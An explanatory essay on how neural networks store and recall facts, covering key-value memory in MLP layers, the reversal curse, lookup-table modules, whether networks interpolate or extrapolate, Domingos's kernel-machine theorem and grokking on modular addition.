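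A fact could also be stored across many neurons. A neuron that computes f(Michael + Jordan + Tim + Duncan − 1) responds to Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, but also to Tim Jordan and Michael Duncan. If each neuron responded to a different set of athletes, many neurons would point to the right sport for each player, and their errors would mostly cancel out. The team called this idea single-step detokenization because each neuron would map the tokens of a name directly to facts about the person.

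This hypothesis turned out to be wrong. If all the neurons read the names directly, the MLP layers would not depend on one another's results, but recall got worse when the researchers cut the connections between layers. Removing a neuron that recognises Michael Jordan should also affect every fact about him, but across the nine facts the team tested, a neuron's importance for one fact was almost unrelated to its importance for another. The only moderate correlation was between the year he entered the NBA and the year of an Olympics, perhaps because both are years. For a typical athlete, the neurons that fed the readout also performed only about 23% of the AND themselves, and earlier layers did the rest.

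Under the other hypothesis, hash and lookup, early layers would scramble each full name into a unique code, so that Michael Jordan's code had nothing in common with Michael Duncan's, and later layers would look up that code. This hypothesis also failed in its pure form. It predicts that a probe can't detect the sport before the lookup begins, but a probe on the summed names alone was right about 50% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Its accuracy then rose fairly smoothly, with a larger step at layer 5. Early layers also responded more strongly to real athletes' names than to new combinations of the same names, which wouldn't happen with pure scrambling.

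A weaker version may still be true. If a layer treated a name as the sum of its parts, its outputs for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would add up to the same total as its outputs for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. On a scale where 0% means the totals are equal and 100% means they are no closer than totals for unrelated names, the MLP layers scored 60% to 70%. Layers with shuffled weights scored 20% to 40%, so training had apparently made the layers treat names less like the sum of their parts.

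The team did find one neuron that looked like part of a lookup. When they compared a baseball player with another athlete, the neuron was more active for the baseball player 89% of the time, and removing it made the model worse at recalling baseball players' sport. But the same neuron also responded to the word "External" in Wikipedia's "External links".

### Why there was little to interpret

Google DeepMind concluded that the search had been close to hopeless from the start. Intermediate results are useful when many cases share them. An image classifier can detect vertical edges because edges help to identify many different objects. In pure memorisation no shared property helps. Many athletes are called George, but that doesn't determine what they play. A neuron halfway through the lookup can therefore only stand for an arbitrary mixture of individuals, such as

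3 × (is LeBron James) + 1 × (is Aaron Judge) + …

Such a neuron is itself a small lookup table, and the network's output is a sum of many of these tables, with no shorter description. One could also describe a network that adds numbers by writing out its neurons in this way, but that network would have a shorter description in terms of digits and carries.

I find this convincing for truly arbitrary pairings, such as the randomly labelled photographs in the last section. It means that the intermediate states need not stand for anything we would recognise, but not that the network looks up a fact in one step, since the experiments showed that the MLP layers build on one another. Real facts are less arbitrary. The team described many of them as memorisation with rules of thumb, like English plurals, where adding an "s" usually works but one has to memorise "children". Relating facts to one another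 might also be useful to a network even when the training task doesn't require it.

### How this memory differs from a table

In a written table, each entry has its own space. In a network, entries overlap. Suppose a layer stores all its facts by adding them into a single grid of weights. When it receives the key for fact i, it returns

(**k**_i · **k**_i) **v**_i + the sum over all other facts j of (**k**_j · **k**_i) **v**_j.

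The first term is the right answer, and the rest is interference from other facts. If two keys of length 1 overlap by 0.1, the layer returns the right value plus a tenth of the wrong one, so the right value is still much the larger part. The interference grows with the number of facts until some answers are wrong.

This untidy arrangement is efficient. Garcia, Liu and colleagues proved in *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) that an MLP layer built this way can store a number of facts proportional to W / log W, where W is its number of parameters. No storage method's capacity can grow faster than that, and giving each fact its own neuron does worse. Their layers also had to tolerate inexact keys, because attention mixes in other words from the prompt. A layer could store every fact correctly in isolation and still fail inside a transformer if the right answers scored only slightly higher than the wrong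 ones.

Large models show some of this tolerance. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 language models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, asking several questions about each. Rephrasing a question had no significant effect in any of 104 statistical tests. A table indexed by exact wording would fail on rephrased questions, so the models must map different wordings to the same stored information.

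The same experiments showed that a model can store a fact but fail to recall it. Calderon and colleagues gave each model the Wikipedia text leading up to a fact, and counted the fact as stored if the model could complete it or answer a question about it. By this test GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, leading models of late 2025, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. But without the passage or a chain of thought, they could not reliably recall about 26% to 34% of the facts. Recall was worst for obscure subjects. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least visited pages and 99.5% from the most visited, but it could directly recall only 63% of the stored facts from the least visited pages, compared with 85% from the most visited. The passage may sometimes have helped a model to guess, although the researchers tried to exclude guessable facts.

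Networks may also store facts in relation to one another. A list of which towns are next to each other is a table. A map drawn from that list contains the same pairs, but it also shows roughly how far apart any two towns are. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, found that transformers can end up with something like the map. In the table version, each item u has an arbitrary vector **e**(u), and a separate grid of weights W records which items go together:

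score(u, v) = **e**(u) · W **e**(v).

In the map version, the vectors themselves hold the information:

score(u, v) = **e**(u) · **e**(v).

To tell these apart, researchers trained a model on a network of points in which many separate paths lead out from one centre. The training data contained every pair of neighbouring points, in both directions, and complete routes to some of the endpoints. The model then had to write the route from the centre to an endpoint whose complete route it had never seen. Choosing the first step is hard with a table of pairs, because the model would have to trace the whole path back from the endpoint before writing anything. The model succeeded even on very large networks. Its vectors for points on the same path had become similar, so it could choose the first step whose vector was closest to the endpoint's.

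Nobody fully understands why this happens. The map was no more compact than the table, and it appeared even when the training data contained only neighbouring pairs. The evidence so far comes from artificial puzzles like this one, and it is unclear how far models store facts about people and places the same way.

### The reversal curse

The best behavioural evidence for table-like entries is that models often learn a fact in one direction only. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, invented celebrities and trained GPT-3 on sentences about them, such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". They wrote 30 versions of each fact, but kept the name and the description in the same order. Then they asked questions in both directions:

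| Order in training | Same order | Reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

Given a description that had followed a name in training, the model assigned the right name no higher a probability than a random one. Berglund and colleagues also found signs of this asymmetry in facts about real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent's name only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name him as her son.

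We would expect this if models store facts as keys and values. Training on "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" creates a key that matches Tom Cruise and a value that favours his mother's name, but it doesn't create a key that matches her. Models easily reverse a fact when it is in the prompt, so the problem is not one of logic. The influence experiments in the last section found the same dependence on order.

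The training objective is one cause of the reversal curse. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama, which predicts the next token, with GLM, which learns to fill in blanks. On one reversal task, GLM got about 80% right and Llama got 0%. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reported much better results on reversal tasks when models were also trained on text with the word order reversed but names kept intact.

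But a model can pass the reversal test without having learned that both directions express one fact. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained models to fill in blanks and then tested them on reversals. On invented celebrities, a BERT model got 86% right and a next-token model with added blanks got 45%. Both scores fell to zero if training never hid the name that the reversed question asks for. The models' internal activity for a fact differed about as much from their activity for its reverse as from their activity for other facts, and a linear probe found no consistent step from one direction to the other. The models had apparently stored each direction as a separate entry, though the probe could have missed a more complicated connection.

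Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, found a fix that is harder to explain as a second entry. They proved that a one-layer transformer trained only on forward facts gives every candidate the same score on the reversed question. Then they added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice", which contain no information about whom Alice married. A simplified grid for one couple shows why this can help:

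| | Answer: Alice | Answer: Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Asked about Alice | 1 | 1 |
| Asked about Bob | ? | 1 |

In a two-by-two matrix with rows and columns for Alice and Bob, the forward fact (Alice's husband is Bob) puts a 1 in the top right cell, and the identity sentences ("Alice is Alice" and "Bob is Bob") put 1s on the diagonal. The remaining cell is for the reverse fact. Training tends towards weights with a low nuclear norm, a measure of complexity. The norm is about 2.24 if the remaining cell is 0 and 2 if it is 1, so training favours storing the reverse fact too. The proof assumes that the model already represents "husband" and "wife" as opposite directions. Identity sentences would not help a lookup table, but training a pretrained model with a billion parameters on them as well raised its success on reversals from almost zero to as much as 50%.

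*Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) gives a related explanation, that models represent the same person inconsistently when the person is the subject of a fact and when they are its object.

The reversal curse has become milder since 2023, perhaps partly because newer models are trained on text that states more facts in both orders. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 directly recalled 82.9% of stored facts when asked in the original direction and 74% in reverse. With a chain of thought, the gap shrank from 9 points to 2, and in multiple-choice questions it disappeared. They concluded that models store the association in both directions but struggle to recall it in one. I am not sure that follows. If a question asks for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son and the choices include Tom Cruise, a model that has stored only who his mother is can still pick him by checking whether her name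 matches. With a chain of thought, the model can suggest candidates itself and check each one in the same way.

### Adding a real lookup table

If transformers use part of their computation to imitate a lookup table, giving them a real one should help. In January 2026, Cheng, Tian and colleagues at DeepSeek and Peking University tried this in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, with a module called Engram. At each position, Engram takes the last two and the last three tokens, converts each group into row numbers with a fixed formula, and fetches the vectors in those rows of a huge table. Different phrases sometimes share a row, and the same phrase can mean different things, so the model compares the fetched vector with its current activity. This comparison gives a number between 0 and 1, and the model multiplies the vector by this number before adding it to the residual stream. The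 number was high at the end of fixed phrases such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way".

One comparison used two models with 26.7 billion parameters each, trained on the same 262 billion tokens with the same computation per token. Both were mixture-of-experts models, which split their MLP layers into many blocks, or experts, and use only a few for each token. One had 72 experts per layer, while the other had 55 and used the saved parameters for an Engram table.

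| Test | Without table | With table |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 48.8% | 50.7% |
| Facts, many of them obscure (PopQA) | 19.2% | 19.4% |
| School and university subjects (MMLU) | 57.4% | 60.4% |
| Mixed reasoning (BBH) | 50.9% | 55.9% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 28.3% | 30.7% |

Surprisingly, the memory table improved reasoning more than recall of trivia. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the way an ordinary transformer uses its early layers to work out what familiar phrases refer to. In an earlier experiment they cite, a model reading "Diana, Princess of Wales" represented only the country Wales in its first layers, then a royal title, and Diana herself only at layer 6. A table can supply much of this information at once, which leaves more layers for other processing. Consistent with this, activity in layer 5 of the Engram model most resembled activity around layer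 12 of the model without the table. The Engram model was also better at finding several items hidden in a long document (97.0% against 84.2%), perhaps because it needed less of its attention for relationships between nearby words.

When the researchers switched off the table in the trained model, it kept 29% to 44% of its performance on factual tests, but 81% to 93% on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the passage. Its TriviaQA score fell to about 15%, which was 29% of its original score and far below that of the model that never had a table. The rest of the network had apparently come to rely on the table for facts it could otherwise have stored itself, though some of the damage may come from removing a part that the model had always trained with.

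The table could replace only part of the network. In smaller models of fixed total size, predictions were best when the table held 20% to 25% of the parameters that are inactive for any given token. At about 60%, the models did no better than those without a table.

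## Do networks only interpolate between their training examples?

Interpolation is harder to rule out than a table of answers, because a rule based on similarity to the training examples can cover any number of inputs. Researchers also use the word "interpolation" in three different ways, and people often cite evidence about one meaning when arguing about another.

In learning theory, a model interpolates if it fits every training example exactly. This is little guide to how well it will handle new cases. In *Emergence in non-neural models*, Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) trained a learning system on arithmetic that wraps around at 61, as a clock wraps around at 12. The system fitted its training examples perfectly in all 30 rounds, but it got almost no new cases right for the first eight. Soon afterwards it got all of them right.

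In geometry, interpolation means that a new case lies inside the convex hull of the training data, roughly the region that the data surround. The critics use the word to mean prediction by similarity to stored cases. Unlike the geometric definition, this is a claim about how the network reaches its answer.

### Inside or outside the training data

The convex hull of a set of points consists of all their weighted averages. If the points are pins in a board, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 brightness values, so it is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. A training set is a set of such points.

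Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argued that in more than about 100 dimensions a new point almost never lies inside the hull. A point is outside as soon as it sticks out further than every training point in a single direction, and a high-dimensional space has a great many directions. For points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, new ones are likely to fall inside the hull only if the training set has more than about

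2^(d/2) / d

points. That is about 50 points for d = 20, but 11 trillion for d = 100.

A network's later layers work on its own internal activity rather than on raw pixels. Balestriero and colleagues therefore also examined a layer of ResNet-18, a widely used image network, where 512 numbers describe each image. They picked a few of those numbers at random and checked what share of test images lay inside the hull of the training images:

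| Numbers used | MNIST (handwritten digits) | CIFAR (small photographs) | ImageNet (large photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 92% | 90% |
| 20 | 52% | 21% | 26% |
| 30 | 14% | 0% | 1% |

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) concluded that networks routinely extrapolate, because they classify new images well even when those images fall outside the convex hull of the training set. They also concluded that being inside the hull has little to do with generalisation.

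Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, objected that they had tested for interpolation in the wrong space. For example, two neurons might each respond most strongly to one position on a line and less to positions on either side. On a graph with one axis for each neuron's activity, two training positions give two points, and the hull of those points is the straight segment between them. As the position moves from one to the other, the activity follows a curve that leaves this segment. Every intermediate position is therefore outside the hull on the graph, even though it lies between the training positions on the line.

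To find the space underlying a layer of 128 neurons, Bonnasse-Gahot trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then reconstructs it. Four to eight numbers were enough to preserve the accuracy of classifiers trained on MNIST and CIFAR. In that small space, the vast majority of test images lay inside the hull of the training images.

The two findings are compatible. Balestriero and colleagues tested data that follow a one-dimensional curve through a larger space. New points still fell outside the hull, because whether they fall inside depends on the smallest flat space that contains the whole curve. The autoencoder straightens the curve first. So whether a network interpolates in this sense depends on the choice of coordinates, and I see no reason why one choice should settle how the network works.

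Bonnasse-Gahot also found that whether an image fell inside the hull predicted mistakes poorly. When the autoencoder used 16 numbers, about half the test images fell outside the hull, and distance to the nearest training image was a much better predictor. This is weak evidence that the network predicts by similarity, because a classifier that worked out the strokes of a digit would also make more mistakes on strange handwriting, which is far from the training images too.

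### Domingos's theorem

Pedro Domingos tried to establish prediction by similarity for all networks at once, in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020). Gradient descent is the standard training method, which moves the weights a little at a time in the direction that reduces the error fastest. A kernel machine is an older kind of learning system. It keeps its training examples and computes

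output = b + a_1 K(x, x_1) + a_2 K(x, x_2) + …,

where x is the new case, K(x, x_i) measures its similarity to training example i, a_i is the weight of that example, and b is a constant. The function K is the kernel.

The proof is short. Let f(x) be the network's output, a single number for simplicity, and let **w** be its weights. The gradient ∇f(x) lists how much the output would change for a small change in each weight. If the training steps are infinitely small, the weights change at the rate

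d**w**/dt = −∇L,

where L is the total error on the training examples. The output for x changes only because the weights do, so

df(x)/dt = ∇f(x) · d**w**/dt = −∇f(x) · ∇L.

The total error is a sum over the training examples. Example i contributes s_i ∇f(x_i) to its gradient, where s_i is how fast the error on that example rises as the network's output for it rises. Putting this in gives

df(x)/dt = −[ s_1 ∇f(x) · ∇f(x_1) + s_2 ∇f(x) · ∇f(x_2) + … ].

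Adding up these changes over the whole of training gives the final output:

final f(x) = initial f(x) − the sum over all examples i of ∫ s_i ∇f(x) · ∇f(x_i) dt.

Suppose a network has two weights and outputs 3 for a training example where the right answer is 5. If the error is half the squared difference, then s = 3 − 5 = −2. Suppose also that the gradient of the output is (1, 2) for this example and (2, 1) for the new case. The product of the gradients is 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4, so one training step of size 0.01 on the example raises the output for the new case by about 0.01 × 2 × 4 = 0.08. If the gradient for the new case were (2, −1), the product would be zero and the example would have no effect on it. In this formula, two inputs are alike if their outputs depend on the same weights in the same way, whether or not the inputs look alike.

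Domingos obtained the form of a kernel machine by adding up the products of gradients over training. He called this sum the path kernel. The weight a_i is then minus the average of s_i over training, with more weight on moments when the two gradients were more alike, and b is the output of the untrained network. Domingos described kernel machines as a method that "simply memorizes the data and uses it directly for prediction", and concluded that deep networks are approximately kernel machines. In slides for a talk, *Deep Networks Are Kernel Machines*, he contrasted this with the usual claim that deep networks discover new representations.

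Real training takes steps of finite size, usually on random batches of examples. Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, found that training with practical step sizes departs far enough from the smooth path to cause significant errors in the formula. In March 2026, Guo, He and Morel, in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, extended the theorem to random batches and to the main training methods, including Adam. They replaced the smooth path with one that includes the random jitter caused by batches. The formula then holds for the network's average output over the random choices, with an error proportional to the step size.

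In this extended version, the similarity measure depends on the training method. With momentum, which carries part of each step over into later ones, an example's influence continues after the step that used it and fades exponentially. Adam rescales each weight's steps according to its recent gradients, so weights with large recent gradients count for less in the comparison. The result describes an average over training runs rather than any particular network. It requires smooth functions, so networks whose neurons cut off sharply at zero satisfy its conditions only within each smooth piece of the function.

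### Do the stored examples do the work?

One complaint about the theorem is that the weights a_i depend on the new case x, as Domingos acknowledged. Bell and colleagues use a strict definition, in which a kernel machine's weights are fixed before it receives a new case. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, called the dependence "difficult to interpret" and pointed out that the exact kernel machine is the output's rate of change at each moment of training.

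Domingos replied that the weights depend on x only through the kernels, and that moving the error terms into the kernel makes every weight −1. This is correct, but the new kernel is an odd measure of similarity. It depends on how wrong the network was about one of the two inputs, so swapping the inputs can change its value.

A better solution, from Bell and colleagues, is to give each training step its own weights. This makes any network trained in this way an exact sum of kernel machines, one per step. These merge into a single kernel machine if s_i stays constant during training and the untrained network gives the same output for every input. Classifiers can meet both conditions, so the objection about the weights can be overcome for them. The first condition holds if we treat the logarithm of each class's probability as the output, because the usual error is then minus the output for the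 correct class, and its slope is always −1. The second holds if the last layer's weights start at zero.

The source of the similarity measure matters more. In an ordinary kernel machine, somebody chooses the measure before training, whereas in the theorem it comes from the network's own gradients, which change as the network learns. Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) found in *Why Do You Grok?* that, in small networks learning to add, the measure hardly changed until the network had fitted its training examples, and then changed drastically.

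Calling something a kernel machine rules out very little if the data can shape the similarity measure. Mohamadi and colleagues note in passing that any learning algorithm can be written as a kernel method with a kernel that depends on the data. For example, a program that adds correctly can store the single example 2 + 3 = 5 and define the similarity of two sums as the product of their answers. The similarity of 20 + 22 to the stored example is then 42 × 5 = 210, and weighting the example by 1/5 gives an output of 42. Formally, this is prediction by similarity to a stored case, but the addition happens inside the similarity measure.

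Domingos's kernel is less contrived than that, but it can also describe exact addition. Take a model with two weights, f(a, b) = w_1 a + w_2 b, which starts with both at zero. Train it on 1 + 0 = 1 and 0 + 1 = 1, and both weights approach 1. The gradient for an input is just (a, b), so the product of gradients for 27 + 35 is 27 with the first example and 35 with the second. Over the whole of training, each example counts with a weight of 1, and the formula gives

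f(27, 35) = 1 × 27 + 1 × 35 = 62.

This model is a kernel machine even by the strict definition, yet it adds any two numbers, however far they are from its two training examples. Its measure of similarity differs from what most people mean by the word, because it scores 27 + 35 as 27 times as similar to 1 + 0 as 1 + 0 is to itself.

The wrap-around arithmetic that Mallinar and colleagues studied is a less trivial case. Their system was a kernel machine, not a neural network, and it adjusted its own similarity measure. After each round, it found which changes to the input affected its output most and amplified those directions for the next round. They gave theoretical evidence that, with the resulting measure, the kernel machine carries out the same exact algorithm that other researchers had attributed to neural networks. So a system can be a kernel machine and also run an algorithm, and we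 can't use Domingos's theorem to determine whether a given network runs one.

A trained network does not carry out the calculation in the formula. To do so, it would need every training example, together with its gradient at each moment of training. The network has only its final weights, which in a large language model are far too few to hold the training text. The formula explains how training produced those weights, but they could still implement many kinds of computation.

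Defenders of the theorem can accept much of this. Guo and colleagues describe a network as storing features instead of raw examples, and making predictions by weighted retrieval from those features. On their account, gradient descent selects features from a range already fixed by the network's design, rather than inventing representations. The theorem also implies that if the gradient for a new input has no overlap with that of any training example throughout training, the network's output for that input stays at its untrained value. Courtois and colleagues found that networks solved simple tasks perfectly even away from their training data, but failed at a harder one, recovering a shape from its boundary, when the inputs were too different from those in training.

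That limit applies to every network trained this way, including one that runs an algorithm. But an algorithm creates overlap by reusing its steps. If a network has one set of weights for carrying a digit, all sums that involve a carry depend on those weights, so training on some of them changes the answers to the rest. The defenders' account is consistent with this. It amounts to a claim that networks match examples instead of computing only if the defenders also specify which kinds of similarity a network can learn.

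### What a fixed similarity measure cannot learn

The claim that networks only interpolate is easier to test if the measure of similarity between examples stays fixed. Very wide networks can behave almost as if it does, because each weight has to move only slightly to fit the data. Several proofs show that a fixed measure describes ordinary networks poorly.

*Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (2019) considers learning the output of one neuron that responds to a single direction in a d-dimensional space. Gradient descent on a single neuron can learn this from on the order of d log d examples. If a kernel treats all directions alike, its error does not shrink to zero, even when the number of examples is any fixed power of d. For d = 1,000, d log d is about 7,000 and d³ is a billion. The network needs fewer examples because it can turn its weights towards the direction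 that matters, while the kernel has to cover all directions.

Daniely and Malach, in *Learning Parities with Neural Networks* (2020), proved a similar gap for parity, where the answer depends on whether the number of 1s among certain bits is odd or even. The learner isn't told which bits count, although part of the data contains hints. *Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels* (2021) restates the result using a penalty that equals 1 for a system that always outputs zero. A two-layer network trained by gradient descent brings the penalty close to zero in a number of steps that grows no faster than some power of the number of bits. Any kernel method whose size is limited in the same way has a penalty of at least 1/3.

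Mohamadi and colleagues proved that, for wrap-around addition, networks whose kernel stays nearly fixed must train on at least a constant share of all possible sums to do well on the rest. Suitably regularised networks without that restriction can do well after training on a share that shrinks as the range of numbers grows.

These results concern simple targets and particular training set-ups, so we cannot infer from them what a language model has learned. They do show that networks trained by gradient descent are not limited to predicting by a fixed measure of similarity. Networks can still be said to interpolate, but only using a measure they have learned, and for parity or addition, learning the right measure is most of the problem.

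### Recovering a missing rule

*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (Gray, March 2026) tests a transformer on a problem where similarity to the training examples gives the wrong answer. The task is to predict a row of 101 cells, each containing 0 or 1. At every time step, each cell takes the XOR of its own value and those of its two neighbours, which is 1 if an odd number of the three values are 1, and 0 otherwise. Three cells can form eight patterns, so the complete rule is a table with eight entries. Gray hid one entry by never scoring the transformer's prediction for any cell where that pattern occurred.

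Suppose the hidden pattern is 110, for which the right answer is 0. These are the other seven:

| Pattern | Bits that differ from 110 | Next value |
|---|---|---|
| 010 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 111 | 1 | 1 |
| 000 | 2 | 0 |
| 011 | 2 | 0 |
| 101 | 2 | 0 |
| 001 | 3 | 1 |

Changing one bit always changes the XOR, so all three of the nearest patterns have the wrong value. The wrong answer also wins if every pattern votes and each bit of difference halves a pattern's vote. It gets 3 × 1/2 + 1/8 = 1.625, and the right answer gets 3 × 1/4 = 0.75. The right answer can't win as long as closer patterns count at least as much as more distant ones. Gray proved this for any hidden pattern, and also that several standard methods, including common kernel methods and random forests (votes among many decision trees), give the wrong answer. Like any corner of a cube, the hidden pattern is also outside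 the convex hull of the others.

The transformer had two layers and predicted four time steps in a row, using its own predictions at each step as the input for the next, so the hidden entry affects the score indirectly. If the transformer wrongly predicts 1 for a cell with the pattern 110, that 1 becomes an input for three cells at the next step. Changing one input to an XOR changes the result, so all three cells come out wrong if their other inputs are right. Training penalises these errors except in cells that also have the hidden pattern.

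Gray also tried a rule that depends on five cells and has 32 patterns, eight of which were hidden. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Rule and training | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Three-cell XOR, each of the 8 patterns hidden in turn, 50 epochs | 8 of 80 |
| Three-cell XOR, the 6 patterns that had never succeeded, 220 epochs | 47 of 60 |
| Five-cell rule, four steps | 10 of 10 |
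| Five-cell rule, four steps, predictions rounded to 0 or 1 | 1 of 10 |
| Five-cell rule, one step | 0 of 10 |

With longer training on XOR, transformers succeeded on four of the six patterns in every run, and on the other two in 3 and 4 of 10 runs. So they can get the missing entry right, but not reliably. The perfect record on the five-cell rule is less informative than it looks, because that rule is not pure XOR and Gray's proof does not cover it.

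The transformer needed training on several steps to learn the five-cell rule. It got 96.7% of the hidden cases right when trained on four steps, but 63.1% when trained on one, about the same as the 62.5% it would have got by always giving the most common answer among those cases. The unrounded predictions mattered because they made it possible to calculate during training how a small change in an early prediction would affect later ones. But on another three-cell rule, some runs with rounded predictions still recovered patterns for which a vote of the three nearest neighbours gives the wrong answer.

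In two of the transformers that solved XOR completely, a probe on the first layer could partly read the values of neighbouring cells but did little better than chance on their XOR. After the second layer, a probe could read the XOR 98.4% of the time. The internal activity was by then organised well enough that random forests trained on it usually got the hidden pattern right too. Predicting from similarity to training examples therefore works once the transformer has processed the input, but not on the raw input.

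The missing entry can be worked out from the later time steps. Gray confirmed this with a program that solves the equations implied by the visible cells. One time step leaves the hidden values undetermined, but two steps give about 31 equations for the 12 or 13 unknown values in each row, and these always have a single solution. The title's "never seen" therefore means that no training label stated the entry, even though the training data implied it.

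The objection does not make interpolation an adequate explanation. Random forests with 500 trees, trained on the same starting rows and visible cells, got at most 0.4% of the hidden cases right, and nearest-neighbour methods got at most 42.5%, both worse than guessing. To use the later steps, a system has to find a value for the missing entry that makes the rest of the data consistent, and similarity between inputs doesn't provide that value.

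But the experiment is much weaker evidence against a lookup table. If the transformer were replaced with a table of eight adjustable numbers, applied to every cell and trained in the same way, a wrong number in the missing row would cause errors at the next step, and gradient descent would presumably correct it. The inference takes place during training, and the finished system could look up the result. Gray's proof that one transformer block can carry out any three-cell rule uses eight neurons that each respond to exactly one pattern, so the block it constructs is itself a lookup table. Gray also fitted the trained transformers' answers with a formula containing products of the three bits, but such a formula can reproduce any table with eight entries.

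A second benchmark avoids the unusual training on several time steps. It uses seven operations on whole numbers from 0 to 63, such as XOR and OR applied to their binary digits. The transformer receives five numbers, for example 12, 9, 6, 7 and 8. It has to find two operations that turn 12, 9 and 6 into 7, then apply the second operation to the intermediate result and 8. XOR and OR work here because 12 XOR 9 = 5 and 5 OR 6 = 7, so the transformer should write 12 XOR 9 = 5, followed by 5 OR 8 = 13. For each of the 49 ordered pairs of operations, Gray trained the transformer on the other 48 pairs and tested it on that one.

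On the missing pairs, the transformer was right 41.8% of the time on average, with a range of 9.2% to 73.2%. A nearest-neighbour method and a simple neural network without attention got none right, and a kernel method averaged 4.3%. In the four cases Gray examined closely, accuracy fell by about two fifths to four fifths when the transformer had to name the operations without writing the intermediate results. For the pair XOR and OR, changing the third and fourth numbers to fit a different second operation made the transformer name that operation 77% to 100% of the time, so it had learned which numbers identify which operation.

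This is evidence that a transformer can recombine familiar operations in a new way, although it was about 90% accurate on pairs it had trained on, roughly twice its accuracy on the new pairs. It doesn't show that recombination requires something other than tables, because Gray also tested a program that worked out a truth table for each operation from the training examples and then tried all pairs of tables. On the seven missing pairs for which Gray reports its results, the program got between 99.2% and 100% right, far better than the transformer. Its tables store how each operation treats individual bits, and it reuses them for every number and every pair, so it is a small algorithm built from lookup tables.

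## Can a network replace memorised answers with an algorithm?

To test whether a network can switch from memorised answers to an algorithm, researchers need a task it can solve either way and a method for telling which one it is using. Most have used modular addition, the wrap-around arithmetic described in the last section. On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 = 1. Modulo 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112, and 100 + 20 = 7. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, so researchers can train a network on some of them and test it on the rest.

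In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on tables of this sort. Each number was a separate symbol with no digits, so a transformer could learn that 5 is closer to 6 than to 90 only from the examples. One transformer, trained on half of all divisions modulo 97, got nearly all its training examples right within 1,000 steps but showed very little sign of generalising for the first 100,000. After close to a million steps, it got nearly all the held-out divisions right too. Power and colleagues called this late jump grokking.

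The wait depends on how much of the table the network trains on. For one operation, combining rearrangements of five objects, when the network trained on about 25% to 30% of the table, each 1% of the data removed lengthened the median wait by 40% to 50%. With plenty of data, there was hardly any delay. On some tables, the transformers failed to generalise at all. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, they fitted the training examples but failed on the rest, even when they trained on 95% of the table.

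A late jump in performance on held-out data doesn't prove that a network has found an algorithm. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found the same delay in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, an older method that predicts by similarity to training cases. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced the delay on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic. They traced it to the overall size of the weights. A network can fit its training data with large weights, but it does well on held-out data only within a narrower range of weight sizes. Researchers have to examine a network's internals to learn what it does after the jump.

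### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a one-layer transformer adds modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the sums, about 3,830, and held out the other 8,939. It soon got every training sum right, but took around 10,000 epochs to get nearly all the held-out ones right. The network has roughly 225,000 parameters. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, it could store the answers to all 12,769 sums about nine times over, so lack of space did not force it to find a method.

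The transformer turns each number a into the angle 2πka/p, where p is the size of the clock (here 113) and k is a whole number called the frequency. It represents the angle by its cosine and sine, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle.

On a 12-hour clock with k = 1, each hour is 30°. The number 10 is at 300°, with cosine 0.5 and sine −0.87, and 3 is at 90°, with cosine 0 and sine 1. To add the angles A and B, the network uses two identities from school trigonometry:

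cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

For 10 + 3, the cosine is 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87, and the sine is (−0.87) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. These are the coordinates of the point at 30°, the position of 1. Wrapping around needs no extra step, because 390° and 30° are the same point on the circle.

The network then gives every candidate answer c a score:

score(c) = cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

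A third identity turns this into cos(A + B) cos C + sin(A + B) sin C, where C is the angle for c, so the output layer only has to take a weighted sum of two numbers the network has already computed. The right answer, 1, scores cos 0° = 1, while 7, on the opposite side of the clock, scores cos 180° = −1.

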